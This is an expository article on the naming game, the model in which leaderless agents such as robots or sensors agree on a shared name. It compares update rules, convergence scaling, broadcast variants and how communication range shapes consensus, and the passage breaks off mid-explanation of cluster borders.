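# How decentralised agents agree on a shared name: the naming game with overlapping exchanges, delays and lost messages

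## The naming game and how it reaches agreement

The naming game is a model in which agents with no leader and no view of the whole group agree on one name for a thing by exchanging candidate names. An agent can be a person, a robot, a sensor or a program. Each agent keeps a list of names and revises it after every exchange, and the game ends when all the lists hold the same single name. That name is a convention, meaning one of several equally good options that works because everyone uses it. Linguists and physicists use the model to study how words spread. Engineers are interested in its practical uses, and Zhang and Lim (2010), in *Noise in Naming Games, partial synchronization and community detection in social networks*, mention leader election and the choice of security keys in sensor networks.

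Agreeing on a name is difficult because many names would work equally well. If one were better than the rest, each agent could find it alone. Instead, agents that start independently start with different names, and nothing about the names indicates which ones to drop. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the name in advance or putting one agent in charge. But *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) considers groups of robots exploring distant planets or deep seas, where nobody can foresee everything that will need a name.

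The game goes back to the computer scientist Luc Steels, who placed five simulated agents on a grid in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (Steels, 1995) and had them invent words for one another and for directions such as "left" and "front". No agent could see the whole language or control how the others spoke. In each conversation, one agent named an object, sometimes after pointing at it. The other replied with its own expression for the object it thought was meant, and the first confirmed or denied that this was right. Each agent tracked how well a word had done over its last five uses, and the worse the record, the more likely the agent was to change the word. After 200 conversations the agents shared almost no words. After 500, all five used the same name for one of the agents. Most of the vocabulary had settled by about 1,000 conversations, though the last meaning took 3,000.

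A decade later, Baronchelli and colleagues simplified the game to see how few rules it needed. They removed the success records and the preference for words that had worked before. They also reduced the world to one object, reasoning that if agents never invent the same word for two objects, the competition between names for each object is independent of the others. Most later work starts from this minimal version.

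### The ordinary rule

Each agent keeps a list of words for the object, called its inventory, which starts empty. At each step, two agents are picked at random, and one (the speaker) sends a word to the other (the hearer).

1. The speaker draws a word at random from its inventory. If the inventory is empty, the speaker invents a word and stores it.
2. The speaker sends the word to the hearer.
3. If the hearer does not hold the word, the exchange is a failure. The hearer adds the word to its inventory and the speaker changes nothing.
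4. If the hearer already holds the word, the exchange is a success. Speaker and hearer both delete every word but that one.

This is the ordinary rule. (In some variants only one of the two agents deletes anything after a success.) Four agents, P, Q, R and S, are enough to watch it work. Here is one possible run, with two invented words, *tavo* and *miru*:

| Exchange | Word sent | Result | P | Q | R | S | Total words | Different words |
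|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. P to Q | tavo (new) | failure | tavo | tavo | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| 2. R to S | miru (new) | failure | tavo | tavo | miru | miru | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Q to R | tavo | failure | tavo | tavo | miru, tavo | miru | 5 | 2 |
| 4. S to P | miru | failure | tavo, miru | tavo | miru, tavo | miru | 6 | 2 |
| 5. R to P | miru | success | miru | tavo | miru | miru | 4 | 2 |
| 6. Q to S | tavo | failure | miru | tavo | miru | miru, tavo | 5 | 2 |
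| 7. S to Q | miru | failure | miru | tavo, miru | miru | miru, tavo | 6 | 2 |
| 8. P to Q | miru | success | miru | miru | miru | miru, tavo | 5 | 2 |
| 9. R to S | miru | success | miru | miru | miru | miru | 4 | 1 |

The fifth exchange largely decided the outcome, and R had an even chance of drawing either word. R and P each held both words, so the exchange would have succeeded whichever word R drew. Had R drawn *tavo*, three agents would have held only *tavo*, and *miru* would have nearly disappeared. Progress was also uneven, with the total rising back to six words after the first success because Q was still spreading the losing word.

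The right-hand columns of the table show two of the quantities that researchers track. Total words is the sum of all inventory sizes, and different words is the number of distinct names that at least one agent still holds. Researchers also track the success rate, which is the probability that an exchange at a given moment succeeds, and estimate it by averaging over many runs. Convergence time is the time until every agent holds the same single word, which is nine exchanges here. Memory use is the peak number of words held during a run, which here is six across the group, or 1.5 per agent.

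Some of these measures can mislead when read alone. After the first exchange above, only one word existed, but two agents had no word at all. A perfect success rate doesn't prove agreement either. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) point out in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* that if every agent held the same two words, every exchange would succeed, but the group would still not have chosen between them. N agents agree when they hold exactly N words in total, all of them the same.

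### Invention, spread, collapse

In a well-mixed group, where any agent can meet any other with equal chance, large runs pass through three phases.

The first phase is invention. An agent invents a word only if it speaks before it has heard anything. It is equally likely to be speaker or hearer in its first exchange, so on average half the agents invent a word, and the number of different words peaks near N/2. *The Naming Game on the complete graph* (Foxall, 2017) proves this and derives the variance. For 1,000 agents, the peak is about 500 words, with a standard deviation of 11. The phase is short because each exchange gives a word to any participant that lacked one. The expected number of agents without a word therefore shrinks as N·e^(−2t), where t is the average number of times each agent has spoken. The last of 1,000 agents gets its first word when t is about 3.5.

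During the spread that follows, the number of different words stays nearly constant while the total number of words in the agents' inventories keeps rising. Nearly every exchange fails, and each failure copies a word into another agent's inventory. The few successes come mostly from pairs of agents that have already met. After t exchanges, the number of such pairs is of order t, out of N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so the success rate should grow in proportion to t/N². In simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 3,000 runs, Baronchelli and colleagues found that the rate was close to 3t/N².

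Then comes the collapse. A word that has become a little more common than the others is more likely to meet a hearer that already holds it, and every success with that word deletes its rivals from two inventories. The total falls, words die out one after another, and the success rate shoots up towards 1. The end of this process, when only two words A and B survive, is simple enough to write down. Let *a* be the share of agents holding only A, *b* the share holding only B, and *c* the share holding both. With time in units of N exchanges, the equations in the 2008 analysis by Baronchelli and colleagues are

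da/dt = −ab + c² + ac

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc

In the first equation, −ab accounts for agents with only A that hear B and become holders of both. The c² comes from pairs of agents that hold both words and succeed with A, and ac is the net gain when an agent with only A meets an agent with both. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

d(a − b)/dt = c(a − b)

So any lead grows at a rate proportional to its size for as long as some agents hold both words. The word that is ahead wins unless chance fluctuations reverse its lead, which becomes less likely as the group gets larger. Foxall contrasts this with the voter model, in which an agent remembers only the last word it heard. A majority in that model does not tend to sustain itself, and agreement on one of two words takes of the order of N utterances per agent, compared with log N in the naming game.

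No word is inherently better than another, but words invented earlier are more likely to win. Across 100,000 simulated runs with 1,000 agents, a word's probability of winning fell exponentially with the time at which it was invented, with a decay constant of about 150 exchanges.

### How long agreement takes

In a well-mixed group of N agents, the total number of words peaks after roughly N^1.5 exchanges, up to a constant factor. The height of that peak and the number of exchanges needed to reach agreement also grow roughly as N^1.5. These exponents were first found in simulations, and *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) gives the exponent for both times as 1.5 ± 0.1. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) still uses N^1.5 as the benchmark for agents built on language models.

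A short balance argument from the 2006 paper explains the height of the peak. Suppose each agent holds *m* words on average when the total is at its maximum. About N/2 different words exist, so if all are equally common, the chance that the hearer holds the word sent is about 2m/N. A failure adds one word to the total. A success removes about 2m, since both agents empty their inventories of all but one. At the peak, gains and losses cancel:

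1 − 2m/N ≈ (2m/N) × 2m

For large N the left side is close to 1, which gives m ≈ √N/2. Peak memory use therefore grows as N^0.5 per agent and as N^1.5 across the group. At the peak, the success rate is about 1/√N. Since the success rate grows as t/N², the peak occurs after a number of exchanges proportional to N^1.5. I trust the exponents more than the constants, because the argument ignores correlations between real inventories.

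Convergence time needs a different argument, described as naive in the 2008 analysis. An agent holding several words can get down to one only by taking part in a successful exchange, so every such agent must succeed at least once before the group agrees. The success rate stays near 1/√N for a long stretch after the peak. A given agent therefore succeeds in any one exchange with a probability of order 1/N × 1/√N, and after t exchanges about N(1 − N^−1.5)^t agents have yet to succeed. That number falls to about one when t is near N^1.5 × ln N. Simulation results show the N^1.5 factor but are too irregular to reveal the logarithm. For a group that starts with only two words, the same reasoning gives N × ln N, and simulations match this, including the logarithm. Foxall proved that a large group almost never agrees much sooner than N^0.5 utterances per agent, but did not prove that it agrees that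 soon.

Baronchelli and colleagues report a run with 10,000 agents in which the total number of words peaked after 620,000 exchanges and the group agreed after 1.3 million. N^1.5 is exactly a million for that group and about 31,600 for 1,000 agents, so the same ratios put the smaller group's peak near 20,000 exchanges and its agreement near 41,000. The balance argument puts its memory use at about 16 words per agent, or 16,000 across the group. Doubling the group multiplies the number of exchanges by about 2.8 and the load on each agent by about 1.4.

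Single runs differ considerably from such figures. In a million simulated runs with 1,000 agents, convergence times did not follow a bell curve, and the time at which total words peaked was a poor guide to when that run would finish. The relative spread in convergence time barely shrank as groups grew, so the finishing time of a large swarm is not noticeably easier to predict, in relative terms, than that of a small one. The collapse does become sharper with size, because the number of exchanges it lasts grows as N^1.25, while the number in the whole run grows as N^1.5. In a large group, the success rate changes very little for most of the run.

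### Converting between units of time

Published convergence times use different units, so they must be converted before they can be compared. Baronchelli and colleagues count single exchanges. The review *Network resilience* (2020) uses a unit of N exchanges, where N is the number of agents, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) calls the same unit a "population round". Foxall's unit of time also contains N exchanges on average, since each agent speaks on average once per unit. Dividing the number of exchanges by N converts it to any of these units. For example, 41,000 exchanges among 1,000 agents make 41 rounds, and N^1.5 exchanges make N^0.5 rounds. In the 41-round run, each agent speaks about 41 times and listens about 41 times, so it takes part in about 82 exchanges.

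Broadcasts, which send one word to every agent within range at once, need their own conversion. In *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks*, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2006) measure time in units of k + 1 broadcasts per agent, where k, the average degree, is the mean number of agents within range of an agent. If k is 9, one unit is ten broadcasts per agent.

The time needed to reach agreement depends on how many exchanges can run at once. At a tenth of a second each, 41,000 exchanges take 68 minutes if they run one after another. If 500 pairs could exchange words simultaneously without disrupting the result, they would take about 8 seconds.

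### Why agreement is always within reach

Under the ordinary rule, no group can disagree forever. Scaling laws leave this open because they describe only typical runs, but the 2006 paper gives a short proof. Any agent can send any word it holds, say A, to another agent twice in a row. If the hearer lacked A, the first exchange supplies it, and the second then succeeds and leaves both agents with only A. If the first agent repeats this with each of the other agents, the whole group holds only A after 2(N−1) exchanges.

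That exact sequence is unlikely, but its probability *p* is above zero from any starting state. The probability that the group is still divided after *k* stretches of 2(N−1) exchanges is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. Once all agents hold only A, every further exchange succeeds and changes nothing.

Agents can also reach agreement when each interacts only with its neighbours, as long as the group is finite and connected, meaning that a chain of neighbours links any two agents. The first agent converts a neighbour with two exchanges, the converted agents do the same to their own neighbours, and A spreads until it has covered the group, again in 2(N−1) exchanges. Foxall states the result for any finite connected network, and Zhang and Lim reach the same conclusion for a version in which the list of words is fixed and only the hearer updates.

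The guarantee gives no useful limit on how long agreement takes. For 1,000 agents, the probability of that particular sequence is below one in 10^11,000, but simulated groups agree after tens of thousands of exchanges through many other sequences. Agreement can take far longer than the well-mixed figures suggest. According to *Network resilience*, clusters with different words coexist practically indefinitely on some real social networks. The guarantee also depends on words not being changed in transit. Zhang and Lim showed that if hearers receive a random word in place of the one sent, however rarely, no state is final, and a group that has agreed will eventually fall out of agreement.

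### What a real system breaks

The ordinary rule relies on conditions that hold automatically in a simulation but are difficult or impossible to guarantee in a group of robots or networked programs. No word is lost, and delivery is instant, so the hearer updates at the moment the speaker speaks. The speaker also gets a reply. As Baronchelli notes, the hearer has to tell the speaker that it holds the word, or the speaker cannot know that it should delete its other words. If that reply had been lost in the fifth exchange of the four-agent game, P would have kept only *miru* while R kept both words.

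The remaining condition is that exchanges happen one at a time. Soni, Perumalla and Li (2022), in *Extending the Naming Game in Social Networks to Multiple Hearers per Speaker*, describe the classical game as having "inherently sequential semantics". Steels had allowed for parallel dialogues, and the 2006 paper notes that the model also applies when any number of agents interact simultaneously, although its simulations let only one pair interact per step. Exchanges between separate pairs can overlap harmlessly, but exchanges in which an agent speaks and listens at once can end in disagreement. Suppose that after the fourth exchange, when P and R each held both words, R sends *miru* to P just as P sends *tavo* to R. Each agent already holds the word it receives, so it keeps that word and deletes the other. P is left with *miru* and R with *tavo*. Both exchanges count as successes, but the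 two agents now disagree, and each is about to receive a reply confirming the word it has just deleted.

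## Choosing who updates after a success

A designer can remove the need for a reply by changing who deletes words after a success. Suppose a speaker holds *tavo* and *miru*, a hearer holds *miru* and *lopa*, and the speaker sends *miru*. Under the ordinary rule, both agents keep only *miru*. Under the hearer-only rule, the hearer deletes *lopa* but the speaker keeps both its words. Under the speaker-only rule, the speaker deletes *tavo* and the hearer keeps both its words. A failure works the same way under all three rules.

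Like the ordinary rule, the speaker-only rule needs a reply from the hearer after every success, but not after a failure. The hearer-only rule needs no replies, because the hearer has all the information it needs when the word arrives and the speaker doesn't need to know the outcome.

Baronchelli (2010), in *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, simulated all three rules in well-mixed groups of N agents, with 30 runs for each group size. Under every rule, the total number of words peaked at about N^1.5 after about N^1.5 exchanges. Convergence time also grew as N^1.5 under the ordinary and hearer-only rules, but as N² under the speaker-only rule. A group ten times larger therefore needs about 32 times as many exchanges to converge under the first two rules and 100 times as many when only speakers delete.

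So the agents can do without the reply only if the hearer knows which object the word is for, as it does in a game with a single object. Baronchelli notes that feedback remains essential in language games where the hearer has to work out the meaning.

### Two words and a probability of updating

The difference between the rules is clearest near the end of a run, when only two words, A and B, survive. Let nA, nB and nAB be the fractions of agents holding only A, only B, or both. Let β be the probability that agents carry out their deletions after a success, so that β = 1 is the usual game. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues introduced β in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* to represent people who hesitate to make up their minds. A machine could skip an update because its processor is busy.

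With time again in units of N exchanges, three kinds of event change nA:

- An agent with only A hears B and becomes a holder of both. The B can come from an agent with only B, or from an agent with both that happens to pick B, so the loss is nA(nB + nAB/2).
- An agent with both hears A and deletes B. The gain is β·nAB(nA + nAB/2).
- An agent with both sends A, which it does half the time, and deletes B if the hearer holds A. The gain is β·nAB(nA + nAB)/2.

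The loss occurs under every rule. The ordinary rule includes both gains, the hearer-only rule includes only the gain from hearing, and the speaker-only rule includes only the gain from speaking. Collecting terms gives three equations, the first of which reduces to the earlier two-word equation when β = 1:

ordinary: dnA/dt = −nA·nB + β·nAB² + ((3β − 1)/2)·nA·nAB

hearer-only: dnA/dt = −nA·nB + (β/2)·nAB² + (β − 1/2)·nA·nAB

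speaker-only: dnA/dt = −nA·nB + (β/2)·nAB² + ((β − 1)/2)·nA·nAB

Swapping A and B gives the equations for nB, and nAB is whatever remains. Subtracting one from the other leaves an equation for the lead, m = nA − nB:

ordinary: dm/dt = ((3β − 1)/2)·nAB·m

hearer-only: dm/dt = (β − 1/2)·nAB·m

speaker-only: dm/dt = ((β − 1)/2)·nAB·m

A lead grows if the factor in front is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The critical value of β is therefore 1/3 for the ordinary rule, 1/2 for the hearer-only rule and 1 for the speaker-only rule. In Baronchelli's simulations of 3,000 agents, convergence times rose sharply near these values, even though the agents could invent any number of words.

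The three thresholds can be seen by following one agent that holds both A and B in a group that otherwise agrees on A. In one unit of time it listens once, hears A, and deletes B with probability β. It also speaks once. Half the time it sends A and succeeds, which gives it another chance β of deleting B. The other half it sends B, and the hearer then holds both words. Under the ordinary rule, the number of agents holding both words shrinks if β + β/2 > 1/2, or β > 1/3. If only hearers delete, the condition is β > 1/2. If only speakers delete, it is β/2 > 1/2, which is impossible because β is at most 1.

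A hearer's deletion thus counts twice as much as a speaker's. A hearer with two words keeps whichever one it hears, and it hears the more common word more often. A speaker with two words picks one at random with equal probability, and the rest of the group affects only whether that choice succeeds.

### What happens below the threshold

Below the critical value, a lead shrinks and the two words coexist. Setting the ordinary equations to zero with nA = nB = b gives

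b = (1 + 5β − √(1 + 10β + 9β²)) / (4β)

(The published formula has 17β² instead of 9β² and does not satisfy the equations.) At β = 0.2, about 21% of agents hold only A, 21% hold only B and 58% hold both. Individual agents keep changing their inventories, but the proportions only fluctuate around these values. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of surviving words rises exponentially as β falls further. At β = 0, no agent deletes anything, so every agent ends up holding every word.

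A finite group will still agree eventually as long as β is above zero, by the same argument as in the usual game. This guarantee is of little use to a designer, because the time needed to escape such a state can grow exponentially with group size (Zhang, Lim and colleagues, 2011, *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*).

The layout of the network can change the threshold. On random networks where agents have similar numbers of neighbours, it stays at 1/3 for the ordinary rule. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the threshold depends on how pairs form. Picking a link at random and assigning the roles by a coin toss leaves it at 1/3. Picking one agent and then one of its neighbours lowers it, whichever of the two speaks, so the group tolerates more skipped updates.

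A game with two words need not have a threshold. Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto (2009), in *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics*, compared the naming game with a model of bilingualism in which agents holding both words have no influence on agents holding one. With β = 1, the two models have the same equations apart from a factor of two in speed. But in the bilingual model the lead grows at a rate of (β/2)·nAB·m, which is positive for any β above zero. Skipped updates therefore make convergence slower, with the time growing as 1/β, but don't prevent it. The naming game has a threshold because agents holding both words keep passing on the losing one.

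### The price of dropping the reply

Even with no skipped updates, the hearer-only rule should take somewhat longer than the ordinary rule to reach agreement in a group of any given size, although the time grows with group size by the same exponent under both. Under the ordinary rule, an evenly split group settles with about 24% of agents holding both words, and a small lead m then grows at a rate of about 0.24m. Under the hearer-only rule, the group settles with a third of agents holding both words and a third holding each word alone, and the lead grows at m/6, or about 0.17m. Once one word has nearly won, the number of agents still holding both words also falls half as fast under the hearer-only rule.

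Zhang and colleagues calculated convergence times for the hearer-only rule with two words and an even split at the start. They chose this rule partly for convenience, because at most one agent changes in each exchange. The convergence time was proportional to N × ln N exchanges, as it is for the ordinary rule. With 100 agents, the group spent most of that time close to agreement, which fits the slow removal of the last undecided agents. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) extends the hearer-only rule to many words and treats its behaviour in well-mixed groups as qualitatively similar to that of the ordinary game.

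The speaker-only rule has no such defence because, with β = 1, its equation is dm/dt = 0, so a lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. The group still agrees eventually, because chance moves the lead up and down until one word disappears. Each exchange changes the number of agents supporting a word by at most one, so after t exchanges that number has typically changed by about √t. Agreement requires a change of order N, which takes about N² exchanges.

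The voter model drifts in the same way. For an even split, Zhang and colleagues put its convergence time at about ln(2) × N² exchanges, or 693,000 for 1,000 agents. The hearer-only rule's time scales as N × ln N, which is about 6,900 for the same group, so it is far faster even if its constant factor is several times larger than one. Speaker-only updating is therefore a poor choice, since it needs a reply and brings almost no benefit.

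### Sending one word to many hearers

Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2007), in *Naming Games in Two-Dimensional and Small-World-Connected Random Geometric Networks*, adapted the game to wireless sensors. Because a radio signal reaches every agent within range, the speaker broadcasts its word to all of them instead of to a single hearer. Each hearer follows the ordinary rule. If at least one of them already had the word, the speaker also deletes its other words, which they describe as done "somewhat optimistically".

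The speaker needs to hear from only one successful hearer, and Lu and colleagues suggest an existing protocol, the "lecture hall" algorithm, for collecting that answer efficiently. In their first version of the work, *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks*, every hearer reported back. The difference affects battery life because, with an average degree of 12, a word takes 13 transmissions if every hearer reports and at most two if one answer is enough. In the example used in both papers, with 1,000 agents and 291 broadcasts per agent, each agent would make about 3,800 transmissions under the first scheme and at most 582 under the second.

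Baronchelli dropped the remaining answer too. The speaker broadcasts and changes nothing, and the hearers update as usual. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* (2016) later used this version, describing it as broadcasting with updates "performed only by the hearer agent". In its survey of variants, *Naming Game on Networks* (2013) also mentions a compromise in which the speaker plays the game with one chosen hearer, while other agents overhear the word and follow the hearer-only rule.

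The single-agent count from the two-word game suggests that a reply matters much less under broadcast. Take an agent that holds both words, has k neighbours, and belongs to a well-mixed group that otherwise agrees on A. For each word it sends, it hears k words, so it gets k chances to delete B as a hearer and, if there is a reply, only half a chance on average as a speaker. Half the time it sends B, and k agents pick up the losing word. The critical β is therefore k/(2k + 1) with a reply and 1/2 without one. With a reply, this is 1/3 for one neighbour, as in the ordinary game, but 0.48 for 12 neighbours. This estimate ignores the layout of a real network, and Baronchelli left the effect of skipped updates under broadcast to future work.

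### Speed and memory on networks

The benefit of broadcasting on a network depends on whether it has hubs. Baronchelli tested the version without replies on homogeneous random networks, where agents averaged eight neighbours, and on heterogeneous ones, where every agent had at least four and a few had very many. Convergence time grew as about N^1.4 on the homogeneous networks and N^1.1 on the heterogeneous ones, though N × ln N also fits the heterogeneous result. For the ordinary pairwise game, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues had found an exponent of about 1.4 on both kinds of network (*Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*).

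Making a heterogeneous network ten times larger therefore multiplies convergence time by about 25 with pairwise exchanges and 13 with broadcasts. On a homogeneous network, the factor is 25 for both. Broadcasting may still finish sooner there because each broadcast updates several hearers, but the exponents are not enough to tell.

Lu and colleagues also report an exponent of about 1.1, but theirs is for broadcasts per agent. The whole group therefore makes about N^2.1 broadcasts, compared with Baronchelli's N^1.1. Their agents are scattered across a plane and reach only nearby agents, and agreement is slow because local clusters have to merge. The gap reflects this network and is weak evidence about the value of a reply.

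Replies or overheard words can also save transmissions, since an agent could stop broadcasting once it knows from them that all its neighbours agree with it. Lu and colleagues estimate that if only agents on the borders between clusters kept broadcasting, the total number of messages would grow as about N^1.68.

Broadcasting uses more memory than pairwise exchange. In the pairwise game on networks, peak memory use across the group grows in proportion to the group size N, so the average load per agent stays constant. Under broadcast without replies, the total grows as about N^1.1 and the load per agent as N^0.1, so a tenfold increase in group size adds only about 26% to the average load. An infinitely large group would need agents with infinite memory, but Baronchelli doubts that the growth would matter in practice.

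Hubs can need far more memory than the average agent. Dall'Asta and colleagues found that in the pairwise game an agent's peak number of words grows as the square root of its number of neighbours, so an agent with 100 neighbours needs about five times the memory of one with four. If all the devices are identical, the designer has to size their memory for the best-connected one.

### Whose word wins

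The choice between pairwise exchange and broadcast also affects which agent's word the group adopts. This matters if the game is used to elect a leader. Each agent then starts with its own identity as its word, and the agent whose identity the group adopts becomes the leader, which might route messages or hand out encryption keys.

Standard leader-election algorithms usually look for the highest identity number. On a grid they take time of order √N, compared with N for the naming game. *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks* recommends them when agents only need a common label. But an attacker can win by adding a device with the largest number the system allows. The naming game gives no number an advantage, so its outcome is harder to rig.

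An agent's position in the network affects the chance that its word becomes the shared name. Baronchelli gave every agent a different word and recorded which word won in each of 10,000 runs on heterogeneous networks. In the ordinary pairwise game, an agent's chance of winning was inversely proportional to its number of neighbours. Under broadcast without replies, it rose almost in proportion to that number.

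With pairwise exchange, the hearer-only rule gave the same bias against hubs as the ordinary rule, so the reversal comes from broadcasting and not from the missing reply. Dall'Asta and colleagues attribute the pairwise bias to how pairs form. A random speaker picks one of its neighbours, so an agent with many neighbours is often picked as the hearer. Hubs therefore spend most of their time listening, and they spread other agents' words rather than their own. When the hearer is chosen first and picks a speaker, hubs talk more and the group agrees faster but uses more memory. Broadcasting gives hubs a similar advantage because each word they send reaches many agents.

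A bias towards hubs may suit a leader that has to route messages. An attacker could also exploit it, because a device that can reach more agents is more likely to win the election. The election is fair only among agents that follow the rule. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that never give up their word and found a tipping point beyond which these agents convert the rest of the group to that word.

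### Several hearers or several speakers

Adding hearers to an exchange speeds up agreement more than adding speakers. Lorkiewicz and Katarzyniak (2014), in *Multi-participant Interaction in Multi-agent Naming Game*, compared the two with ten agents, ten objects and no feedback. The agents saw two objects at a time and learned which word went with which object by adjusting the strength of each association. With one speaker and one hearer per exchange, they needed about 2,500 to 3,400 rounds to agree on all ten names. With one speaker and five hearers they needed 200 to 300, and with five speakers and one hearer they needed about 750.

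A round with five speakers contains five transmissions, however, so 750 rounds require about 3,750, which is no better than pairs. With five hearers, each round needs only one transmission. Even counting every word received, the total is 1,000 to 1,500, less than half the highest figure for pairs. Extra hearers also reduced the number of words in circulation, while extra speakers increased it because more agents had to name an object before they had heard a name for it. These agents are more complex than those of the minimal game, so the direction of the results is a better guide than the exact numbers.

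In the broadcast schemes so far, each hearer decides for itself whether the exchange succeeded, but in some models the hearers decide together. *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025) describes a unanimity rule, under which an exchange succeeds only if every hearer holds the word, and a union rule, under which it succeeds if at least one hearer does. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) points out that, with the union rule, the speaker and a single hearer can bring a group of any size to one word. Both rules are harder to implement than an ordinary broadcast because each hearer must find out what the others hold before it can update.

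### The rules compared

The table gives speed as the total number of exchanges or broadcasts needed for agreement, and memory as the peak number of words across the group. The last column shows the share of updates that agents can skip before a small lead stops growing.

| Rule and setting | Reply needed | Speed | Memory | Skipped updates tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pairs, well mixed | After each success | N^1.5 | N^1.5 | Up to 2/3 |
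| Hearer-only, pairs, well mixed | No | N^1.5 | N^1.5 | Up to 1/2 |
| Speaker-only, pairs, well mixed | After each success | N² | N^1.5 | None |
| Ordinary, pairs, random networks | After each success | N^1.4 | N | Up to 2/3; can be higher with hubs |
| Broadcast with reply, agents on a plane | From one successful hearer | N^2.1 | About N | About 1/2 (estimate) |
| Broadcast without reply, random networks | No | N^1.4; N^1.1 with hubs | N^1.1 | About 1/2 (estimate) |

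## Setting range, density and movement

How quickly these rules work depends on which agents can hear one another. In a well-mixed group, words spread across the whole group before many exchanges succeed. An agent with a dozen neighbours hears the same few agents repeatedly, so neighbours soon agree among themselves, often on a word that agents across the arena have never heard. The group then splits into clusters, which are sets of neighbouring agents that already share a single word, and spends most of the run settling which cluster's word survives.

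A designer can influence this through the signal's range, the density of agents and how they move.

### Average degree and its two thresholds

Suppose N agents lie at random in a square of side L, and each can hear any other within a distance d. A circle of radius d covers a share πd²/L² of the square, so the average degree is

k = πNd²/L²

Doubling the number of agents doubles k, and doubling the range quadruples it.

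When k is about 1, a broadcast reaches one other agent on average. Below that value, many broadcasts go unheard. When k is about 4.5, the separate patches of agents join into one network that includes most of the group, so a word can pass from agent to agent across the arena even if none of them move. Lu and colleagues take the 4.5 figure from Dall and Christensen's *Random Geometric Graphs*.

*Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* calculates the group sizes at which a swarm of kilobots crosses these thresholds. Kilobots are small, cheap robots that exchange infrared messages, with a range of 10 cm in this paper. The real range varies from robot to robot, so in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) had their robots ignore messages from more than 7 cm away. The shorter range halves the average degree, which doubles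 the number of robots needed.

| Arena | Range | Robots for k = 1 | Robots for k ≈ 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m square | 10 cm | 32 | 143 |
| 45 cm square | 10 cm | 6 | 29 |
| 1 m square | 7 cm | 65 | 293 |
| 45 cm square | 7 cm | 13 | 59 |

Crossing the second threshold does not connect everyone. An agent placed at random has no neighbour with a probability of about e^(−k), so among 143 agents with k = 4.5, one or two will typically have none. *Bootstrap Percolation on Random Geometric Graphs* (2012) puts the threshold for connecting the whole group at k = ln N, which is 6.9 for 1,000 agents. At that value, the expected number of isolated agents is still one. Reducing this to an average of one isolated agent per hundred runs requires k = ln N + 4.6, or 11.5 for 1,000 agents. Lu and colleagues used k of about 12 in most of their simulations.

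Walls reduce the number of neighbours an agent has, and the formula does not account for this. *Impact of boundaries on fully connected random geometric networks* (2011) shows that isolated agents occur mostly near the edges and especially the corners, where part of each agent's circle falls outside the arena. An agent in a corner has only a quarter of its circle inside, so if k is nominally 12, it averages three neighbours and has a 5% chance of having none. The effect is largest in small arenas. For 35 robots with a 10 cm range in a walled 45 cm square, the formula gives an average degree of 5.4, but the true figure is about 4.3, just below the threshold.

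### Agents that stay put

Lu and colleagues simulated up to 5,000 stationary agents scattered over a plane. A group of N agents with an average of k neighbours each produces only about N/(k + 1) different words, because each invention supplies a word to about k neighbours, who then do not invent their own. For 1,000 agents with an average of 12 neighbours, that is about 77 words, compared with 500 in a well-mixed group that talks in pairs. The total number of words peaks after about one broadcast per agent. Small clusters of agents that share a word form soon afterwards, and almost all later change happens at their borders. Large clusters grow as small ones disappear, a process that physicists call coarsening. In the illustrated run, coarsening lasted for nearly all of the 291 broadcasts per agent.

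Averaged over 1,000 runs, convergence time grew as N^1.10 broadcasts per agent with an average degree of 12, and as N^1.07 with an average degree of 50. At the lower degree, each agent in a group ten times larger needs about 12.6 times as many broadcasts. Coarsening theory predicts similar growth, proportional to N, if the typical width of a cluster grows as the square root of time and the group agrees when one cluster is as wide as the arena, because the time is then proportional to the arena's area. But the clusters in these simulations widened more slowly, with an exponent between 0.35 and 0.40 instead of 0.5, which would imply that convergence time grows as N^1.25 or faster. Lu and colleagues suspect that their groups were too small to show the true exponents, so extrapolating N^1.1 to far more than 5,000 agents is risky.

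For a fixed number of agents N, convergence time fell with the average degree k as k^−2.6, as long as k was small compared with N. Doubling k therefore cuts the time about sixfold. Since k is proportional to the square of the range d, time falls as d^−5.2, and a 10% longer range cuts the number of broadcasts by nearly 40%.

The N^1.1 growth applies when the arena grows with the group. Adding agents to an arena of fixed size also raises k, and combining the two exponents suggests that broadcasts per agent then fall as N^−1.5. This is only an extrapolation, but it is consistent with simulations of moving agents in *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, where convergence time in seconds fell as the group in a 1 m arena grew from 10 agents to 500.

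Agents with a longer communication range reach more neighbours but also interfere with more of them. Studies of other methods of reaching agreement have found both effects. In *DANCeRS* (2025), robots reached a joint decision in fewer iterations when their range was longer. In *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023), longer range helped under one communication scheme, but under another it caused more conflicts once the swarm had more than 60 robots.

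As in well-mixed groups, the finishing time of a larger group was no easier to predict in relative terms.

### Why only border agents hold several words

An agent deep inside a cluster hears only the word it already holds, so only agents near a border can pick up a second one. This does not explain why the border stays narrow. An undecided agent can pass on both its words, so a band of undecided agents might be expected to spread.

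Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, explain why it does not, using a line of agents under the ordinary rule. Everyone on the left holds A and everyone on the right holds B. Sooner or later an agent at the join hears the other side's word and holds both. Each exchange can then change the border in one of two ways:

- The undecided agent drops a word. This happens if it hears either neighbour, or if it sends a neighbour the word that neighbour already holds. The probability is 3/(2N) per exchange.
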